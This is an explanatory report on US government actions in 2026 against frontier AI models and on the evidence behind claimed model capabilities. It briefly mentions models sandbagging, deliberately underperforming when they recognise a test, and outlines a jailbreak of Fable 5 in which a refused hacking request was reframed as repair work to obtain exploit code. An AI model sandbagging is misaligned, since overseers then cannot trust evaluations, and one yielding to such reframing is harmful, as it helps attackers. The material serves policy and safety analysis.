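# Government decisions based on claimed AI capabilities, and the gap in evidence behind them

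## Claims, demonstrations and independent tests

Governments base decisions about frontier AI models (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time) partly on capability claims. A capability claim is any statement, by anyone, about what a model can do, with or without evidence. In June 2026, one such claim led to a model being taken off the market. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic had released two days earlier. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls at about 5:30 p.m. the next day, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

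### The models and their safeguards

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release, largely because of its skill at hacking. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers get similar tools. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which its launch post describes as one underlying model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and the public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards. Because the model is the same, evidence about the raw ability of Mythos 5 also applies to Fable 5, but evidence about safeguards does not. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)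 reported that the company kept the same division for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and redirect them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. It is called narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

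### A ladder of evidence

Support for a capability claim can be roughly ranked in six levels, from weakest to strongest: bare assertion, selected examples, the developer's own tests with methods stated, tests by outsiders on tasks they choose, replication by others, and observed effects in the world.

People can have different levels of evidence for the same claim. To Anthropic, the letter of 12 June was a bare assertion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The officials had more evidence because Amazon had shared a report with them, though part of the message came by phone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding on a call about something else, and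 White House staff referred him to the Treasury Secretary.

Chosen examples are better evidence, since outsiders can at least inspect them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the April model, describes a few of the model's discoveries at length. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such an example shows that the model found a flaw of this kind once, but not how often it can do so. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and the post acknowledges that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight.

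Over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details and admitted that some of its claims were "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the withheld documents. A hash alone is no evidence that a bug is real, but once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the text hasn't been changed.

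The same post also reports a test by the developer and states its method. Anthropic took flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and had both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to write working exploits, or code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A comparison on a fixed task is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, though Anthropic picked the task, ran both models and counted the successes.

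Independent verification means a test by a party that neither built the model nor made the claim, with enough access to disprove the claim if it is false. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Private evaluators such as Irregular, XBOW and Apollo Research also test models, often with access that the developer grants. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", and used it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

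Replication has been harder to obtain. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) took six flaws that they could link to Mythos Preview through public records, gave three other models the files containing them, and asked the models to find a vulnerability. Six of 54 attempts found the target flaw. This lends Anthropic some support, since the flaws were evidently not obvious. It is only a partial replication, because David and Gervais did not test Mythos Preview and had to leave out the most dramatic claims, which concerned closed-source browsers and exploits that Anthropic had published only as hashes. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the three models. The results list it as Claude Opus 4.7, but the methods section gives an identifier for Claude Opus 4 with a date in May 2025. If the identifier is right, that part of the comparison used a model about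 a year old.

Governments ultimately care about effects in the world, but these arrive late and have causes that are hard to separate. The research group Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview (*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos*, 2026). But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on the search. Epoch AI treats this as a real possibility in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The ladder is therefore only a guide, and a well-controlled test by a developer can be more informative about a model's ability than a real-world statistic with several possible causes.

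The evidence gap is the difference between the level of evidence a decision rests on and the level it needs. A government needs little evidence to ask a company for a briefing, but much more to pull a commercial model from all its users, and the kind of evidence depends on the reason for pulling it. In June an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That reasoning supports withdrawing Fable 5 only if the bypass gave users access to abilities above that bar, and the direct way to check is to give weaker models the same requests. According to Axios, Anthropic's officials made that comparison in conversations after the government had told the company that the controls were coming.

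### Four statements that need separate evidence

Much of the public argument about Fable 5 ran together four different statements:

- The model has a dangerous ability.
- People can get round its safeguards.
- Getting round them gives an attacker something that other tools do not.
- Harm is likely.

The statement about other tools concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Fable 5 is a good example of how one of the four statements can be true without the others.

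On launch day there was strong evidence for the dangerous ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attack chains, and Fable 5's underlying model was at least comparable. But nobody had shown a serious way past the safeguards. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to Anthropic, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic said openly that it expected some narrow jailbreaks.

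Amazon researchers then found a bypass, but there is little evidence that it added any risk. They presented a security request that Fable 5 had refused as ordinary repair work, and the model complied. It identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight produced the same demonstration.

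Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, came to a similar view after reading Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had chosen to show her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she goes further and argues that the behaviour was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have responded to the finding by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing it as isolated.

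Even if Amazon's researchers had found a bypass that released skills no other tool offers, harm would still depend on whether attackers learned the technique and how much work they needed to turn it into an attack. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks has separate scores for "capability gain", which measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, and "discoverability", which measures how easily someone else could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that only its finders know, and that they report at once, could score very high on capability gain and close to zero on discoverability.

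AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that scores on hacking benchmarks do not estimate the probability of real incidents.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that completes a hacking task can do that task under those conditions, but a model that fails may have done so because of how it was tested. Getting a model to show the most it can do, which evaluators call elicitation, includes giving it suitable tools, good instructions and enough computing power.

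Computing power alone makes a large difference to a model's score. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that it may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow hacking problems were solved only once the cap reached 10 million tokens, and that no model finished "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. It rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI argues that if the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

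In their rediscovery experiment, David and Gervais allowed each stage of a run 250,000 input tokens and 15 minutes. The three models they tested had a low success rate under these tight limits, but David and Gervais say this does not show that the models could never find the bugs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, makes the point more generally, arguing that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

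A score that stays flat as the computing budget grows is ambiguous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that extra computing power may not help on that task, or the test may have given the model no way to use it.

In AISI's first published evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version released to Glasswing partners had completed the exercise in three of ten attempts.

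Frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and some may underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging that O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence. AISI found that every model's score on a health benchmark levelled off within the institute's usual budget, and it is trying to work out the smallest budget at which a negative result becomes informative. An official who receives a reassuring score should ask what budget the testers used and whether the score had levelled off.

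### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

A developer has the model months before anyone else, can run it without safeguards, and sees how customers use the finished product. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks. Outsiders see what the company shares with them, and the company sometimes has good reason to share little, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

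Carlini and colleagues estimated that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, partly by extrapolating from 198 reports that professional reviewers had checked by hand. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is a respectable check, but Anthropic hired the reviewers, and nobody outside could draw a new sample from the undisclosed reports. Companies with early access provide some of the missing evidence. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products when it used Mythos Preview and two other models, which fell as the company gave the models more knowledge of its systems.

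Evaluators say the imbalance may get worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that once models can recognise a test, outsiders will need to see a model's internal workings ("white-box" access) to verify claims about whether people could lose control of it.

The developer's advantage is weaker when someone else makes the claim. Amazon produced the report on Fable 5, and Anthropic had to reconstruct the government's case from a document it believed to be the basis of the order. Almost nobody else could check either company's reading of the document. When Moussouris published her account, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

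## What US officials decided in 2026, and on what evidence

US officials acted three times between April and July 2026 on claims about what frontier models could do. In April they warned the heads of large banks about Mythos Preview. In June they imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. They have published almost nothing about their evidence. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, usually to defend their own side.

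### April: a warning to the banks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

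Officials had heard from Anthropic before that day. The company said it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with them ahead of the release. Reuters confirmed the meeting in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas), but neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported what Anthropic showed the officials or whether any of them had seen the model at work.

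Officials could also read the technical post Anthropic published with the model, where it described the OpenBSD flaw and the Firefox comparison. None of the post's examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was an attack on a web browser that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. AISI published the first government test results six days after the meeting, so on 7 April all the public evidence came from Anthropic's own tests and examples.

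That was probably enough to justify asking the banks to check their defences, as Bessent and Powell did. It would have been reasonable advice even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Central banks abroad also responded quickly. By Friday 10 April the Bank of Canada had met that country's main banks about Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

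It is less clear who decided to keep the model from the public. Anthropic presented this as its own decision, but on 10 April Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In the remarks Bloomberg quotes, Hassett did not explain what the officials needed to figure out or how they would test it.

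### The quarrel over wider access

Ten days after the announcement, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By then, Treasury and other agencies were interested in using Mythos Preview themselves, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials feared that hackers could use such a tool to break into the financial system, but banks and agencies could also use it to fix their software first. Both the fear and the interest in access rested on the assumption that the model was about as good as Anthropic said.

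The next disagreement was over who else should get access. Nolan reports that Project Glasswing began with 12 launch partners and later added about 40 more US software companies, after consultation with US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

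One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls when it found out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any such threat. Some news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Neither report gives evidence for the alleged ties.

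This dispute matters for what happened in June because, according to a Washington Post report that Nolan relates, the longer list damaged trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, part of the government wanted the controls before Amazon had found anything, and for a different reason. While a bypass is evidence about a model's safeguards, a suspect customer is evidence about the company's judgement in choosing who gets the model, and would be a concern even if the public version's safeguards were perfect.

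### The Amazon report reaches Washington

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the release of Fable 5, planned for 9 June, and that the government did not object. Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story in the Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days before its release. The department restricted the model three days after it was released.

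Amazon's researchers had since found their bypass, and Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Bessent. By Nolan's account, Jassy described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The Financial Times' sources put the conversation on Friday, and they also understood his concerns to extend beyond Anthropic. It is therefore uncertain how much of what Jassy told Bessent was a warning about one product. Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

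Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes a much stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials had something close to replication if the five companies found the workaround themselves, but still only one finding if the companies called because they had heard about Amazon's report. Neither outlet names the five companies or describes what they found, and Anthropic said that, as far as it understood, the government had received one potential jailbreak.

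By Friday morning, officials had Amazon's report, Jassy's explanation of it, several worried phone calls, and whatever the Commerce Department had learned from testing the model before its launch. The report was real evidence that the safeguards had a gap, but Anthropic and the administration spent the rest of the day disagreeing about whether the gap let anything dangerous through.

### The letter of 12 June

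Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a story by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, carried by News Times, says that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

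The letter had the effect of a ban, although its terms allowed Americans to keep using the models. Under the "deemed export" rule, which Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore barred access for a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, which it did that evening. Its older models stayed available.

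Officials may have expected this result, since they had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. But they did not say so in the letter, and the type of order they chose was a bad fit for the problem they had stated. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the model for defence. The order also cut off foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have helped to fix the bypass.

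The bypass makes it harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards for its vetted partners, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about where the underlying model might end up. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that worry, including the possibility that China would copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The worry may have been a separate reason for the order, or it may have carried over from the earlier quarrel over the telecommunications company. The letter gives no reason for the order, so it can't be used to tell which.

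### Sacks's account

The administration's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, who still advised the president. Sacks wrote on X over the weekend that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's guardrails. The description fits Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration told Anthropic about the jailbreak and asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks alleged that Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not a serious risk.

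In the passages that Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that he also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. In another post that weekend, he said that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

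Other officials supported him anonymously. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that export controls were a last resort. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. An administration official complained that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," and that it had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible.

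Part of the officials' anger was about Anthropic's conduct and whether they could trust the company. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had clearly told Anthropic beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI, so officials expected a quick and serious response. One official claimed that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

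### Anthropic's account

Anthropic replied publicly on the night of the order. It complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and argued that the bypass was narrow and minor. It said that in the demonstration it examined, the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic argued that it had never promised perfect safeguards. It said that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Its plan was to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and to watch for misuse so that it could stop an attack quickly. By that standard, Amazon's finding was the kind of small failure Anthropic had said to expect. The company warned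 that if the government recalled models whenever someone found a narrow bypass, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

People close to Anthropic also disputed the officials' account of the phone calls. They told Fox Business that the first call contained only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details. They also said that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that Amodei was not at any retreat, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

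### Where the accounts conflict

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, that Anthropic said it thought the bypass was minor, and that the model was still online when the letter arrived. They disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix anything, which may depend on what each side meant by a fix. Security experts told the Financial Times that repairing this type of weakness would take weeks of research, and Anthropic's own repair, a new classifier, took until the end of June. Nobody could have built it in 90 minutes, so on Friday afternoon the choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it amounted to a demand to withdraw it. Officials could therefore call Anthropic's answer a refusal in good faith, even if Anthropic sincerely believed it had not refused a repair. None of the published accounts shows whether Anthropic offered to work on a patch that afternoon.

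Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but it already knew of the finding from Amazon, which had shared it with Anthropic before telling the government. Anthropic still lacked confirmation that this finding was the government's concern, and any argument for why the finding was serious. It was reasonable to want both before withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

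Sacks's account has a bigger gap in evidence. Somebody could test whether a bypass amounts to a working cyber weapon, but in his published quotations Sacks offers no test and instead cites the standing of the partner who found the bypass. Amazon's researchers were well placed to find a bypass, but their credibility does not show how much damage an attacker could do with it. Anthropic at least named a comparison that others could repeat, although it too was asking officials to take its word on Friday afternoon.

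The two sides also dispute the timing. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday, but Anthropic's side says it had no contact before the 90-minute warning. If the warning came at 1 p.m., the deadline passed at 2:30 and the letter followed almost three hours later. The long, fruitless calls that officials describe could have happened in that interval, in the afternoon instead of the morning.

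### Did government specialists check the bypass first?

The government employs people at CAISI and the NSA who could have judged Amazon's report. The public record of the order does not show whether they did so before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and this is the most important gap in that record.

Only one official, Jeffrey Kessler, has answered questions about the order under his own name. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about the reports that Jassy had raised the alarm. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed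 to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and said it did not need one.

Kessler's answer suggests that CAISI had assessed the model, and other reporting supports that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But it also describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decision and concludes that its evaluations had little influence. Politico's list of the officials who weighed in, which Transformer repeats, includes Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler, the national cyber director and three White House aides, but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, which from context appears to be 15 June, three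 days after the order.

A pre-launch evaluation also could not have covered a bypass that Amazon found afterward. CAISI might have learned how capable the model was and how strong its safeguards seemed, which would have helped officials interpret Amazon's report. But someone still had to try the bypass and compare the results with what other models could do, and Kessler did not say that anyone had.

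The evidence about the NSA's role is weaker still. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that draws on Politico's reporting, reports that a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings and that the government regarded this as "proof". If that is accurate, the decision rested on much better evidence than Anthropic knew about. But the claim is second-hand and comes from an unnamed official defending the order. It is also unclear what the NSA verified. Its specialists may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not really dispute, and not that it gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, which Anthropic denied.

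There is some evidence that CAISI assessed Fable 5 before its release, and one anonymous claim that the NSA checked Amazon's findings. The record does not show whether any government specialist measured the added risk of the bypass before the letter went out. Members of Congress knew no more than the press, and on 18 June, six days after the order, a letter to the Commerce Department published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the department's action.

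### How the models came back

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday 15 June, including Nicholas Carlini, first author of the technical post on Mythos Preview. The officials said Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and the White House science adviser. Nolan reports that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place.

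Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off the market. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that he had decided suitable safeguards were in place. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching someone who should not have them. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

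Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which is odd if the bypass was the whole problem. The order makes more sense if officials cared most about knowing who had the model, as the word "diversion" and Kessler's later phrase about "dissemination" suggest. Officials could inspect Mythos 5's short list of users, but Fable 5 was open to anyone, so preventing misuse depended entirely on its safeguards. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

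Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 with the government's help. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government's own specialists at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

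Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a letter in which Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on later releases. The government has not explained which of these steps was decisive, or whether a better classifier alone would have been enough. It also has not published any analysis showing that the original bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said.

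### GPT-5.6: a limit without a stated finding

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and made them available only to a small group of partners. In its launch post, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. This time there was no public order and no known bypass.

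OpenAI wrote that it had shared the names of its partners with the government, but press reports described more government control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government approved each of about 20 partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

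Of the three cases, this request had the least evidence behind it. The Information traced the request to concerns at the White House offices in charge of cybersecurity policy and of science and technology policy. The administration reportedly believed that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hackers and hostile governments could get the models. That is a reason to examine a model before its wide release even if no one has found a problem with it, and none of the reports mentions a problem. Fortune (2026) describes only a general concern in Washington about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and of an OpenAI model that it calls GPT-cyber.

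Officials may have had the more specific worry that Sol had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could harden its own systems first. The request would follow from that rule if officials thought it applied to Sol, but they did not say publicly that Sol had reached that level or how they would measure it. OpenAI described Sol as its most capable model so far and said that it came with the company's "most robust safety stack to date".

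Mythos-level capability also cannot explain why the preview covered all three models. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and that Luna was its cheapest option. If that description was accurate, holding back Terra and Luna did not keep a new ability from the public. The government may have wanted to check the description, or OpenAI may have found it simpler to launch the three models together. It is unclear from the public statements whether the request named all three.

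Some outside evidence was available to officials. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. No report says that US officials drew on AISI's work when they made their request.

OpenAI complied, but it called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Refusing would have been difficult because, two weeks earlier, the government had shown what it could do to a company that kept a model online. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

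The clearance came on Tuesday 7 July, and OpenAI set the public launch for that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with the situation, reported that the clearance followed additional testing by CAISI and meetings between OpenAI and officials. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, and Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that the US authorities had not publicly confirmed the approval. CAISI's findings were not public either. According to Transformer, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The tests may have shown that GPT-5.6 was less capable than officials feared, that its safeguards were good, or that two weeks had been enough time to prepare. Each would be a different reason to release the model, and what the next developer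 should expect depends on which one applied.

The table rates the three decisions on the ladder of evidence described earlier, giving the highest level that the public record supports for the day of each decision. Officials may have had stronger evidence that they kept secret.

| Decision | Known evidence that day | Level on the ladder | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: warn banks about Mythos Preview | Anthropic's briefings and technical post | Developer's own tests, with methods stated | What Anthropic showed officials |
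| 12 June: impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report; calls from at least five other companies; a reported pre-launch test at Commerce | Outside test for the existence of a bypass; bare assertion for its gravity | Amazon's full report; what the other companies found; any NSA or CAISI check of the bypass |
| 26 June: ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview of its plans and the models' capabilities | Bare assertion | The specific concern; the results of CAISI's later tests |

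## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

A decision based on thin evidence can still be right. US officials published no finding against GPT-5.6 before they asked OpenAI to hold it back, but waiting for one would also have been a decision, with its own risks. People who favour early action argue that some harms from AI would be large and hard to undo, that evidence of them arrives late, and that the companies with the best evidence may keep it to themselves. If they are right, a government that demands proof before it acts will often do nothing, even when the danger is real.

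### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or even harmful, and these can become entrenched, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report surveys the science on general-purpose AI. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts worked on it. It makes no policy recommendations, and it contributes to the case for early action mainly by explaining why the evidence is slow to arrive.

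One reason to act before the evidence is complete is that a model's faults may not show until people use it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. Companies also have weak incentives to look for harms that fall on other people, and outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month.

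Some decisions also cannot be corrected later. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can copy them and run the model privately, and the developer can never recall it.

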